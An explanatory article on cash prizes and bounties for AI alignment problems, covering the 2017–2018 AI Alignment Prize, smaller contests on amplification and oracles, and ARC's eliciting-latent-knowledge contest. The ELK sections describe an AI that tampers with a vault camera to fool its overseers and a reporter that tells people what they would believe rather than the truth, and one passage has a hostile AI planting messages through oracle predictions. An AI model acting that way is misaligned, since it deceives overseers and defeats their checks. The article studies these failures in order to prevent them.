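# Prizes and bounties for alignment problems offered to outside researchers

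## What is offered, to whom, and how an entry is judged

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models. Some of it is closer to mathematics or philosophy, and deals with systems so capable that people could no longer check their behaviour by watching it. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, asks whether there are unusual situations in which a system would undermine human control. ARC argues that testing the system on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by the tests. Small groups of researchers therefore also look for ways to examine the inside of a model.

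Since 2017, several alignment groups have offered cash to outsiders. ARC gave two of its reasons in 2022, when it ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible training strategies, so it wanted more ideas. A major purpose of the money was also to support newcomers until they understood the problem well enough to contribute.

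Someone offering a prize may also want to find out whether a problem is as hard as it looks. Five people who have failed to solve a problem for a year can't easily tell whether it is hard or they share a blind spot, and a few dozen independent attempts give some evidence. A quick solution shows that the problem was easier than the group thought, but a contest that nobody wins is weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because the prize may just have been too small or the explanation poor.

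Unlike a grant-maker, who picks a recipient and pays for effort, a prize-giver pays only for a result and does not have to guess who will produce it or how. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the literature on prizes and reports a rule of thumb that they are most useful when the goal is clear and the path to it is not. Delaney adds, in the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, that a valid solution should be easy to verify. The path to solving alignment is certainly unclear, but a large part of the difficulty is whether anyone can state the goal clearly enough.

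The general evidence for prizes is thin. Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes (those with criteria announced in advance) on innovation itself. It examined the competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. Challenge Works (2026), which has designed and run more than a hundred prizes and so has no motive to play them down, also finds that robust evidence is lacking.

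### Contests and bounties

In a contest, entrants submit what they have by a deadline, and judges compare the entries and divide a prize fund among the better ones. A bounty is a fixed sum promised to whoever first meets a stated condition, such as proving a conjecture, and it can stay open for years. Challenge Works calls contests "best-in-class" prizes and bounties "first-past-the-post" prizes. It says that contests favour quality and novelty but require more complex judging, while bounties favour speed.

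A contest usually ends with a payment because some entry is always the best submitted, so the payment alone is little evidence of progress. A bounty is paid only if someone achieves a specified result. However, someone who nearly achieves it earns nothing unless the offerer makes an exception, and competitors have reason to keep their intermediate findings to themselves. Delaney suggests paying for partial results, and for promising failures, on condition that the finder shares them. Real offers often combine the two designs. ARC's 2022 contest, for example, had a deadline, but ARC promised a minimum sum for every proposal that passed a fixed test.

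How a contest divides its prize money also seems to affect how novel the entries are. Challenge Works describes a randomised trial by Graff Zivin and Lyons, who ran a software contest with $15,000 in prize money. One group competed for a single prize and the other for ten smaller ones. About a third of each group submitted something, and the average quality was similar, but judges rated the entries for the single prize as more novel. The difference came entirely from teams, whose work was about 25 percent more novel under the single prize. An offerer who mainly wants surprising ideas might take that as a reason to concentrate the money, though one who wants to find and encourage newcomers has a reason to spread it.

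### Four degrees of precision

Offers also differ in how precisely the offerer defines the problem. The invented examples below are ordered from least to most precise. Two concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights.

| What the offerer hands over | Invented example | What decides the payment |
|---|---|---|
| A broad topic | Write the most useful essay you can on keeping powerful AI systems under human control. | Judges' opinion |
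| An informal problem with a test for failure | Describe a way to train a household robot to admit breakages that works even if the robot can hide the pieces. | Survival against counterexamples |
| A mathematical statement | Prove or disprove: for every network with *n* units, some network with *n*/2 units gives the same output to within 0.01 on all inputs between 0 and 1. | A proof or disproof |
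| A scored computation | Write a program that estimates, from a network's weights, how often it answers "yes"; the lowest average error on 1,000 hidden networks wins. | A numerical score |

For prizes further down the table, judging takes less work and writing the question takes more. The writer has to find a theorem or a number to stand in for the worry about human control, and the substitute may fit badly. Delaney is pessimistic that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to some narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. ARC's experience partly supports this view. When it announced a scored contest in June 2026, it described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". But it also said that its research had developed to the point where people could now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined metric.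 How precisely a prize question can be written therefore depends on how far the research has come, and a question about a problem at an early stage may have to be loose.

### What each way of judging can reward by mistake

Judges' opinion is the only method that works for an essay on a broad topic. Its weakness is that judges can reward an entry for resembling what they already think. Delaney warns of entrants who guess what the panel wants to hear and work on looking good instead of being good. If judges and entrants share a mistaken assumption, nothing in the procedure will expose it. Relying on judges' opinion can also deter people from entering. In a short 2022 study of whether to launch a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities relayed ARC researcher Mark Xu's point that entrants need to know what a winning proposal requires, and that a stranger won't give up months of work when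 the standard is the approval of five alignment researchers. Challenge Works reports that participants may also leave after the start if they come to see the criteria as too subjective.

Judging entries by counterexample leaves less room for the judge's taste. A counterexample is a described case in which a proposal fails. Suppose an entrant proposes to give the household robot a bonus for every breakage it confesses. The judge might describe a robot that smashes cheap cups in order to confess. This counterexample is valid if the description is coherent and the proposed training would favour such behaviour, even if nobody builds the robot. The entrant must then repair the proposal or give it up.

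A proposal may survive this method only because the judge ran out of time or imagination. Vagueness also helps an entry, because an entrant can always reply that they meant something else, which is presumably why ARC asked for proposals precise enough to implement without guessing. A judge who accepts any conceivable failure will also reject proposals that would work in every situation that actually arises, and ARC acknowledged that the situations behind its counterexamples might never come up in practice. A person still has to decide whether an objection is fair, and whether it is new or a restatement of an old one. After the 2022 contest, ARC conceded that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls".

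A mathematical proof is usually far easier to check than to find, which is the main attraction of proof as a standard, but the people who pose a problem can still miss errors, both in their own proofs and in entrants'. In 2025 two researchers offered bounties for results about natural latents, variables that explain the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from each part alone. They later published their own proof of one result under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The post now opens with a note that a step in the proof "turned out to be invalid" and that they could not repair it. A new proof followed a year later.

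Software that checks every step can remove that kind of mistake, but it can't check whether the statement captures what the offerer cared about. For example, the invented conjecture in the table can be disproved by taking any network that no half-sized network matches exactly and multiplying its output by a million. A discrepancy that was far too small to matter is then much larger than 0.01. The disproof is correct and earns the money, but the offerer has learned almost nothing about whether networks can be compressed, only that the question should have measured the error relative to the size of the output. The offerer can fix the statement and offer the bounty again, so an easy refutation has some value, though not the value the bounty was meant to buy.

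Judging entries by a numerical score leaves the least to the judges' discretion, but it also invites the most direct exploitation. "If you make a large prize with bad win conditions, people will Goodhart you," Delaney writes, meaning that entrants will raise the measured quantity without delivering what it was supposed to measure. In ARC's 2026 contest, entrants estimate a neural network's average output within a limited compute budget. ARC warned them from the start that its tool for counting operations was "definitely hackable", for instance by altering the counts held in memory, and made them responsible for not exploiting it. In *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, AIcrowd, the company hosting the contest, then banned all computation that the counter does not record.

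A harder problem than cheating is that entrants can win honestly with a method that the offerer finds uninteresting. ARC hoped for algorithms that work out the answer from the weights, but the best entries in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. The rules permitted sampling, and ARC had said that it wanted whatever performed best. The organisers nevertheless changed the shape of the networks for the second phase to make other methods more competitive. ARC had also reserved a separate prize for its favourite algorithmic contribution, so the contest relies on a judge's opinion as well as the score.

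### Who counts as an outsider

When we ask who answered an offer, an outsider means anyone who was not working with the offerer on the problem when the offer went out, even someone who had worked on alignment for years at another organisation. Writers on prizes usually use the word to mean someone from a different field, and the best-known arguments for asking outsiders are about those people.

Some data support those arguments. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, a study of 166 science challenges involving over 12,000 scientists, found that people were more likely to supply a winning solution the further their field was from the problem's. Challenge Works cites Kay's work on the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, where 18 of the 26 teams were unconventional entrants. It also cites an analysis of 9,661 software contests, in which Boudreau, Lacetera and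 Lakhani found that each additional competitor lowers the average effort, since everyone's chance of winning falls, but raises the odds that somebody finds an exceptional solution. The gain outweighed the loss on problems that draw on several domains of knowledge.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to alignment. The science challenges were discrete problems from company laboratories, which a chemist or physicist could attempt without learning a new field. Many alignment problems are stated in the vocabulary of one research group. The 2022 Rethink Priorities study expressed doubt that people from other fields would do well on such problems, and suggested explicit engineering tasks instead. (Its author had spent about sixteen hours on the question and called the result very preliminary.) A colleague quoted in the study raised the opposite worry, that if most entrants are already alignment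 researchers, then "we're just redirecting alignment work towards certain problems". A prize won by an established researcher at a neighbouring group can still bring the offerer an idea, but it doesn't enlarge the field.

### What counts as a new idea

For these prizes, a new idea is an approach or result that the offerer says it did not already have, whether or not it is new to the world. Only the offerer can judge this, because nobody else knows what its researchers tried and abandoned. Even an offerer acting in good faith can easily mistake a suggestion that resembles something it half-considered for something it already knew. The offerer also has conflicting incentives, since reporting many new ideas makes the expense look worthwhile, while reporting few makes the group look thorough.

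The number of prizes ARC awarded in 2022 is higher than the number of ideas that were new to it. ARC reserved its largest prize for a proposal it had not considered, but said it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. It later reported that several submissions had contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples "new to us", while most explored approaches it had also considered. ARC gave no count of the new ideas more precise than "several".

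A bounty on a conjecture gives firmer evidence, because the offerer states publicly and in advance that it lacks a proof. Any proof that arrives is therefore new to the offerer, though the offerer may have already thought of the method and failed to carry it through. Neither design can establish that the result depended on the money. Delaney notes that a prize need not have caused the work that wins it, and Challenge Works found only a limited number of studies, on prizes of any kind, that convincingly tested whether the results would have come without the prize.

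## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018: an open call without a set problem

The earliest and least specific of these offers came on 3 November 2017, when Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two writers on the discussion forum LessWrong, promised $5,000 for publicly posted work "advancing understanding of AI alignment". Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, provided the money. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran the prize four times in a little over a year and then stopped.

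Mowshowitz and Slepnev wanted technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about AI more intelligent than people, and ruled out work on the dangers of existing systems. Entries could be any length but had to contain new ideas and be first published online during the contest. The fund would go to between one and five winners. The judging would be subjective, and Christiano would make the final decision. When someone who worked on alignment professionally asked whether to leave the contest to others, the organisers replied that they didn't want to exclude experts. They would also accept a paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought. In *AI alignment topics*, which is probably the list of subjects that the rules linked to, Christiano wrote that he expected his funding to go to topics outside the usual research paradigms or to researchers with unusual backgrounds.

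| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | from 12 people | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

That makes $60,000. (The summary page LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

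### Who won

The organisers tripled the first fund because the entries were much better than they had expected. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement* that Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won $5,000 and five others won $2,000 each. The five were Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI; Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld of the Foundational Research Institute; and John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, who had no affiliation.

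In the second round, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University won $5,000 for a long paper on the ways a learning system can become misaligned. Garrabrant won $4,000, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute $3,000, Kosoy $2,000 and Alex Zhu, who was unaffiliated, $1,000. The third round had only two winners, Kosoy, who received $7,500, and Alexander Turner, a graduate student, who received $2,500.

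Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the winners of the final round in their post *Announcement*. Turner received $7,500, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared $7,500 for a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each.

Fourteen people won awards, but Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner had a part in eight of the seventeen and took more than half the money. One reader remarked that no winner seemed to have a full-time occupation other than alignment. Turner objected that during round three he had been researching molecule design and finishing coursework, and had worked on his entry in his spare time. By the time he won again, he was a former intern of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019). He is the clearest case of the prize rewarding a newcomer as he entered the field, though he had developed his first winning idea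 for his internship application.

### Three of the winning ideas

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. For example, a school that wants children who read well might select them by the number of books in their homes.

- **Regressional:** the homes with the most books are partly flukes, such as an inherited library, so the children will on average read less well than the count suggests.
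- **Extremal:** a home with fifty thousand books may be a warehouse, where the ordinary relationship between books and reading no longer holds.
- **Causal:** sending books to every family may achieve nothing if the books were only a sign of parents who read aloud.
- **Adversarial:** families who learn of the rule will buy books by the metre.

Distinguishing the problems matters because they need different remedies. Discounting a high score for luck addresses the first but not the last. An entrant in the second round worked with Garrabrant to turn the post into a more formal paper, so at least one winning idea contributed to later work within months.

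Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* set out a programme for a mathematical theory of learning agents, in which safety properties would be theorems. A central quantity is regret, which is the reward an agent could have collected had it known its environment from the start, minus the reward it actually collects. A regret bound is a proof that this difference stays small across a class of environments. Many standard bounds assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can learn by trying everything. Outside a simulation, some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that tries everything will eventually make one.

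Kosoy's earlier entry on delegative reinforcement learning, which won in round one, shows how the programme handles this. At each step the agent either acts or hands the decision to a human adviser. If the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and takes the best action at least occasionally, the agent can learn from the adviser which actions are safe, and Kosoy proved a regret bound despite the traps. The theorem depends on those assumptions about the adviser, and it applies to an idealised agent, not the neural networks that companies train. The argument for working this way is that informal talk about what an AI "wants" is unproductive. Petillo writes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that without precision, disagreements become "a clash of intuitions".

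Work on the agenda continued after the prize ended. Kosoy lectured on it to trainee researchers and wrote a master's thesis proving regret bounds for agents that represent their uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* later offered $50,000 for contributions to the agenda.

Turner's fourth-round paper was about side effects. A robot that has to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase, and nobody can list in advance everything it ought to leave alone. Turner gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which need not resemble anything people care about, and subtracts a penalty from its reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the score the agent could still reach on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, the penalty is proportional to

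Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|.

Breaking the vase lowers the score available on any goal involving the vase, so the robot has a reason to walk around it. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it also penalizes gaining abilities, which discourages the agent from seizing resources it doesn't need.

### Judging without a problem

The contest set no specific problem, so the judges had to decide what counted as progress as they read the entries. Their published reasons, a sentence or two for each winner, don't apply a single standard. They praised Garrabrant for a clear write-up, Kosoy's second entry for rigour, and Zhu for good framings that had prompted "a surprising amount of good discussion". They said they weren't fans of Maxwell's overall proposal, but they gave him a prize because they liked the philosophical ideas that came with it.

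The rules called for novel ideas, but the judges also rewarded exposition. They commended Everitt and Hutter for tying together earlier work, and Kosoy's agenda partly for being more accessible than previous writing on the subject. They described something as new only occasionally, as with Oesterheld's "angle of attack". Their notes are therefore almost no help in counting the ideas that were new to Christiano or the organisers.

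Slepnev sent feedback to many entrants and repeatedly raised one objection, which he wrote up as *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*. Entrants kept designing systems out of parts such as empathy, respect or human values, which nobody knows how to build. He compared this to building a bridge with materials from the far bank. One entrant answered that every software design begins with unspecified components, and that reducing an impossible problem to several extremely difficult ones is still progress. Slepnev thought fundamental science was a better comparison than software design. He judged entries by whether they advanced his understanding, and he told this entrant that many pages of software design had not done so.

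Each of them had a point. Breaking the problem into parts helps if the parts are easier than the whole, but in many such designs "a component that knows human values" is as hard as the original problem. The call itself was partly responsible, because people invited to contribute to alignment in general will be tempted to solve all of it. Slepnev wondered whether to tell entrants to "advance the frontier of understanding by one inch", an instruction that would have been unnecessary with a set problem.

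### Whether the money changed anything

Two winners credited the prize with getting their work published. Garrabrant had left *Goodhart Taxonomy* about a fifth written in a drafts folder for months, and said that finishing it for the contest started him writing in public. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, and thought that without the prize the agenda would probably have stayed unwritten or come out much later. Both were already in the field, and the prize got them to write down their ideas, which is useful when a field shares its ideas mostly through conversation.

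A reader complained that Everitt and Hutter's paper, at 67 pages, had obviously been under way before the contest, so the $5,000 had bought nothing. Christiano replied that he wanted good alignment work to reliably earn money, and that if the judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make up a story about how the prize had caused it. The incentive he describes is real, but his answer changes the prize's purpose from getting additional work done to paying for good work in general, and the second aim needs a fund that people can count on for years.

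### Why entries fell

The decline was steeper than the totals suggest, because the fourth round stayed open for five and a half months and the first for only two. Slepnev attributed the interest in the first couple of rounds to novelty, and he had no good ideas for making the prize grow after that. Another participant thought about thirty people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research tried it early on, saw how polished the winning entries were, and gave up. This person had felt the same way in round two. Others said they had stopped bothering because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. A reader of the original announcement had already asked in November 2017 what chance an amateur had if professionals were submitting too.

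Part of the fall may also have come from entrants running out of half-finished work to submit. Garrabrant's draft and the 67-page paper were both in progress before their rounds opened, and people don't build up work like that every ten weeks. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the organisers never carried out the survey of entrants that Turner suggested.

People also disagreed about whether the decline in entries would have continued. A critic of the decision to stop argued that fewer entries mean better odds of winning, so the numbers should level off. Slepnev replied that nobody does good safety work for a chance at $5,000, that prestige was the stronger incentive, and that prestige shrinks as entries do. The odds did improve, from about one award for every seven entries to four for every ten. Round four was the first to open after people could see how few were entering,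 and it drew ten entries, while round three had drawn entries from twelve people. That could be a levelling-off or, given round four's longer window, a further fall, and another round would have helped show which.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they were ending the prize because participation was slowing and they didn't think it was worth continuing in its current form. In the discussion below the post, Slepnev said he had suggested cancelling it, mainly because a project without growth isn't fun to work on. Another participant, apparently Christiano, still thought the prize was a good way to spend money and that the main burden was the time it took. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

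One commenter, asked what would be a better use of money, suggested AI safety camps, where newcomers do research in teams. The commenter called them "significantly more effective" but gave no figures. A plausible reason is that camps support people while they learn, instead of paying only the winners afterwards. Someone in the thread, apparently Slepnev, came to think that beginners need gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better. Someone replied that experienced mentors were already the scarcest resource in the field, and that money would not produce more of them.

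### Two narrower contests

While the second round was open, Christiano ran a separate contest with a much more specific question. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach to alignment, iterated amplification, was doomed. In this approach, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and giving those to copies of an AI. Training then produces a faster AI that imitates the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats with the new AI as the helper. Christiano wanted critics to name a problem, try the natural fixes and show that they fail. He made no promise that his decisions would be defensible.

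Wei Dai won $5,000 for points about whether an AI can learn to accept human correction from small, separate pieces of a task. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security. Christiano hoped to make the system hard to corrupt by letting each helper see very little. Langlois observed that simple parts, once connected, can very often carry out any computation. The system could then run a hostile input as a program, even though no single helper had seen anything harmful. William Saunders added that helpers who see little are also less able to notice such an input. Saunders won the remaining $2,000 for a different post, which Christiano classed as clarification rather than a new observation. Christiano said the exercise had clarified his thinking. Neither he nor the organisers said as much about most entries to the open prize.

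Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) narrowed the task further, offering $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. It specified two oracle designs. One picks its answer from a short list. The other earns its reward only when a random event erases the answer before anyone reads it, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating the reader. One of Wei Dai's suggestions was to ask the second kind to predict the best alignment posts of some future period, as people would write them if they never saw the prediction.

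Slepnev, now an entrant, found a flaw in the scheme. If a hostile AI arose during the period the oracle was predicting, it could plant a message in what the oracle predicted, and a series of oracles with overlapping periods could carry that message back through decades. The discussion also produced a fix, which was to stop using oracles for a while after any erasure. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, published more than nine months after the deadline, Armstrong gave Slepnev $150 for finding the flaw, the largest share of the money he had set aside for ideas that didn't quite work.

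The narrower contests drew more specific answers, but not from new people. Wei Dai won money in both of them and in the last round of the open prize, Saunders won in both, and Christiano himself collected $50 from Armstrong for criticising another entry.

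## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem and the contest rules

In 2018 Christiano paid critics to find faults in a plan of his own. Nearly four years later, ARC offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 to propose a way of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it had set out three weeks earlier in a long technical report. The problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is how to train an AI system to answer straightforward questions truthfully whenever it has the information to do so, even when people cannot check the answers.

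### The vault and the camera

Their running example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and a great many traps and other devices, too many for the owner to operate well by hand. The owner therefore builds an AI system in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor learns to forecast. It takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and produces the video that the camera would record next.
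2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

This procedure selects a sequence by what the camera will show, not by what happens to the diamond. The search might find a sequence that stops a thief, or one that lets the thief hang a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The two videos look equally good, and if the sequence is long and complicated, people can't tell which kind it is by reading it.

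More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues object that a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them, and that the owner would be installing sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI. They would rather use the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one, then its calculations must somewhere represent the picture in front of the lens. This is latent knowledge, which means information that the predictor uses but its output doesn't reveal. If the predictor truthfully answered the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

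The owner adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The natural way to train it is on cases people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and visible. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The owner hopes it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

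### Two reporters with the same training loss

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and answers accordingly. The other, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

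The invented cases below show how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | Predicted video | In training? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs up a picture crookedly and takes the diamond | Diamond, with the edge of a picture visible | Yes | No | No | No |
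| A machine swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

The training loss measures how far a reporter's answers are from the labels. In the simplest version it counts mismatches. Write *h*(*x*) for the answer a person would give in case *x*, *t*(*x*) for the true answer, and *T* for the set of training cases. The loss of a reporter *r* is then

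*L*(*r*) = the number of cases *x* in *T* where *r*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*).

The human simulator answers *h*(*x*) in every case, so its loss is zero whatever the training set contains. The direct translator answers *t*(*x*), so its loss is the number of training cases that people label wrongly. The owner has chosen cases that people label correctly, so this loss is also zero. Adding the perfect fake to the training set would make matters worse, because people would label it "yes" and the direct translator's correct answer would increase its loss.

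Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which of the two would emerge from training, and that the possibility of getting the human simulator is enough to make them look for a better method.

### Why better labels may not be enough

One remedy is to label some cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick a colleague who is watching, and then supply the right answer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9. The colleague checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and declares the diamond safe. A reporter that imitates the colleague gets this case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right, and so does the direct translator. This imitator will fail only later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors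 that no person knows.

AI assistants could teach people such facts, which would let people label more cases. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but object that training them could take too much computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK must leave the finished system able to do its original job about as well and as quickly as it would have without a reporter, and must add only a little computation to training. Otherwise a developer who trained an honest reporter could lose out to one who didn't.

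They concluded that labels alone would probably not separate the two reporters, and that training would also have to take into account how a reporter arrives at its answers.

### Builder and breaker

ARC searches for such a method through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people who label the data reason. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can then ask for more details, and wins the round by showing that the scenario is inconsistent or that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all. Otherwise the builder has to propose another strategy.

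In ARC's main scenario, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Given some observations, one can use it to calculate how likely each value of the other variables is. A reader of *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that introduced the problem, asked why anyone should think that people reason like this. The question is fair, but a strategy intended for every possible case still has to work in this one, because the scenario is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. Christiano and colleagues add that it would be strange if a method could handle a messy real network but failed on a tidy one.

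The breaker also has to describe a case where the question is about something concrete, the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and the model understands the question and has the information that shows the answer is wrong. A stolen diamond replaced with a fake qualifies, but a dispute over whether a recut diamond is still the same diamond would not. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means for a model to know something. They argue that they don't need to yet, because every strategy so far fails in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew.

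Their main reason for demanding success in every case is that a strategy might work until AI systems can outwit people and then fail quickly, leaving little time to find another. They also think the standard speeds up research, since they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. The drawback is that the breaker never has to show that a failure is likely. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano put the burden of proof on the builder.

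### A penalty for complexity

One of the simplest strategies is to penalise complicated reporters. Training then minimises *L*(*r*) + *C*(*r*), where *C*(*r*) measures how complicated the reporter is to specify. Since both reporters have zero loss on the labels, training selects the one with the smaller *C*.

This seems to favor the direct translator, which needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks. The breaker answers that the simulator's complexity depends only on the person, while the translator's also depends on the predictor, which may represent the world very differently from how we do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that specifying a human mind takes 1,000 units and that a person uses 200 concepts.

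| How the predictor represents the room | Translator for all 200 concepts | Translator for one concept | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| As solid objects | 200 | 1 | 1,000 |
| As molecules | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| In a form much further from human concepts | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The translator needs far fewer units than the simulator with solid objects but more with molecules, so the builder proposes training a separate reporter for each question. Finding diamonds among molecules takes only 10 units, while the simulator still needs a complete human mind to answer even one question. The breaker defeats this proposal by moving to the last row, where a single concept takes 5,000 units.

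Christiano and colleagues illustrate the breaker's move with a predictor that describes a room in ever more basic physical terms, down to fields, and a reporter that has to count the people in it. They concede that the example isn't very realistic, and that nobody could extend it forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to understand. The counterexample therefore shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work on a system that someone actually builds.

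A cleverer option is for the builder to penalise a reporter for relying on results that come late in the predictor's calculation. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has established that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator may need the whole predicted video, because the picture in front of the lens might tear an hour later and reveal the theft.

The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and steals the real one only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe will say the diamond is safe. It does so earlier than an honest reporter could, and gets a smaller penalty.

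### What ARC offered to pay for

LessWrong's index page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* dates the contest's announcement to 3 January 2022. Entrants had to submit a precisely described training strategy. ARC listed nine features of a hypothetical world, drawn from the counterexamples it already had, and a strategy had to work in a world with all nine. Entrants could also argue that some features were impossible or contradicted one another.

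Several of the nine generalise the examples above. The predictor may be arbitrarily large, and translation arbitrarily complex. People's beliefs may be settled before the truth is. After some kinds of tampering, no later experiment would reveal that anything was wrong. ARC also warned entrants that, whatever quantity a strategy rewards, the breaker will imagine a model that chooses its answers to maximise it.

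| What the entrant supplied | Prize |
|---|---|
| Any strategy that handled the listed counterexamples, so that ARC would have to describe something new to defeat it | $5,000 |
| A promising idea that ARC had already considered, or a proposal with a new counterexample, a clarification of the problem or some other point of interest | Between the two |
| A strategy that ARC had not considered, and that seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat | $50,000 |

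A winning strategy therefore didn't have to solve ELK. ARC expected to keep finding counterexamples, and would pay $5,000 even for an approach it had already thought of and knew how to defeat, as long as defeating it required a counterexample that wasn't on the published list. Paying entrants partly to retrace ARC's own steps makes sense if the aim is to find people who can do the work. Someone who submitted several proposals would get at least what the best one would have earned alone, but not necessarily a separate prize for each.

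The conditions could also become harder during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with credit and a counterexample that every later entry had to handle. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for the same idea, but it also meant that an idea that would have won a prize early in the contest might win nothing a few weeks later.

Before the contest opened, ARC gave retroactive prizes to four people who had already made proposals: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It then added counterexamples to their proposals to the list that new entrants had to address. Maxwell, who had also won money in the 2017–2018 prize, had suggested training a model to predict what a sensor would show if someone installed it. People could then consult the predictions for thousands of imaginary sensors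 that the AI had never had the chance to tamper with.

Christiano replied that such a model would learn only from real sensors. Given a description of one that didn't exist, it might treat the description as a sign that something odd had happened to the data, and predict accordingly. And if the sensor had existed, the AI might have found and tampered with it, so the "correct" reading might be false.

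Another suggestion was to look for a short series of actions that would expose the tampering. Christiano imagined an AI whose tampering takes 10*N* + 100 steps to carry out and *N* steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps could be undone in 10. Tampering that took 3,100 steps would take 300 to undo, which is more than the 200 steps needed to carry out the simpler tampering from scratch. A search for short routes to suspicious evidence would therefore rate the most thoroughly corrupted vault as safer than an untouched one.

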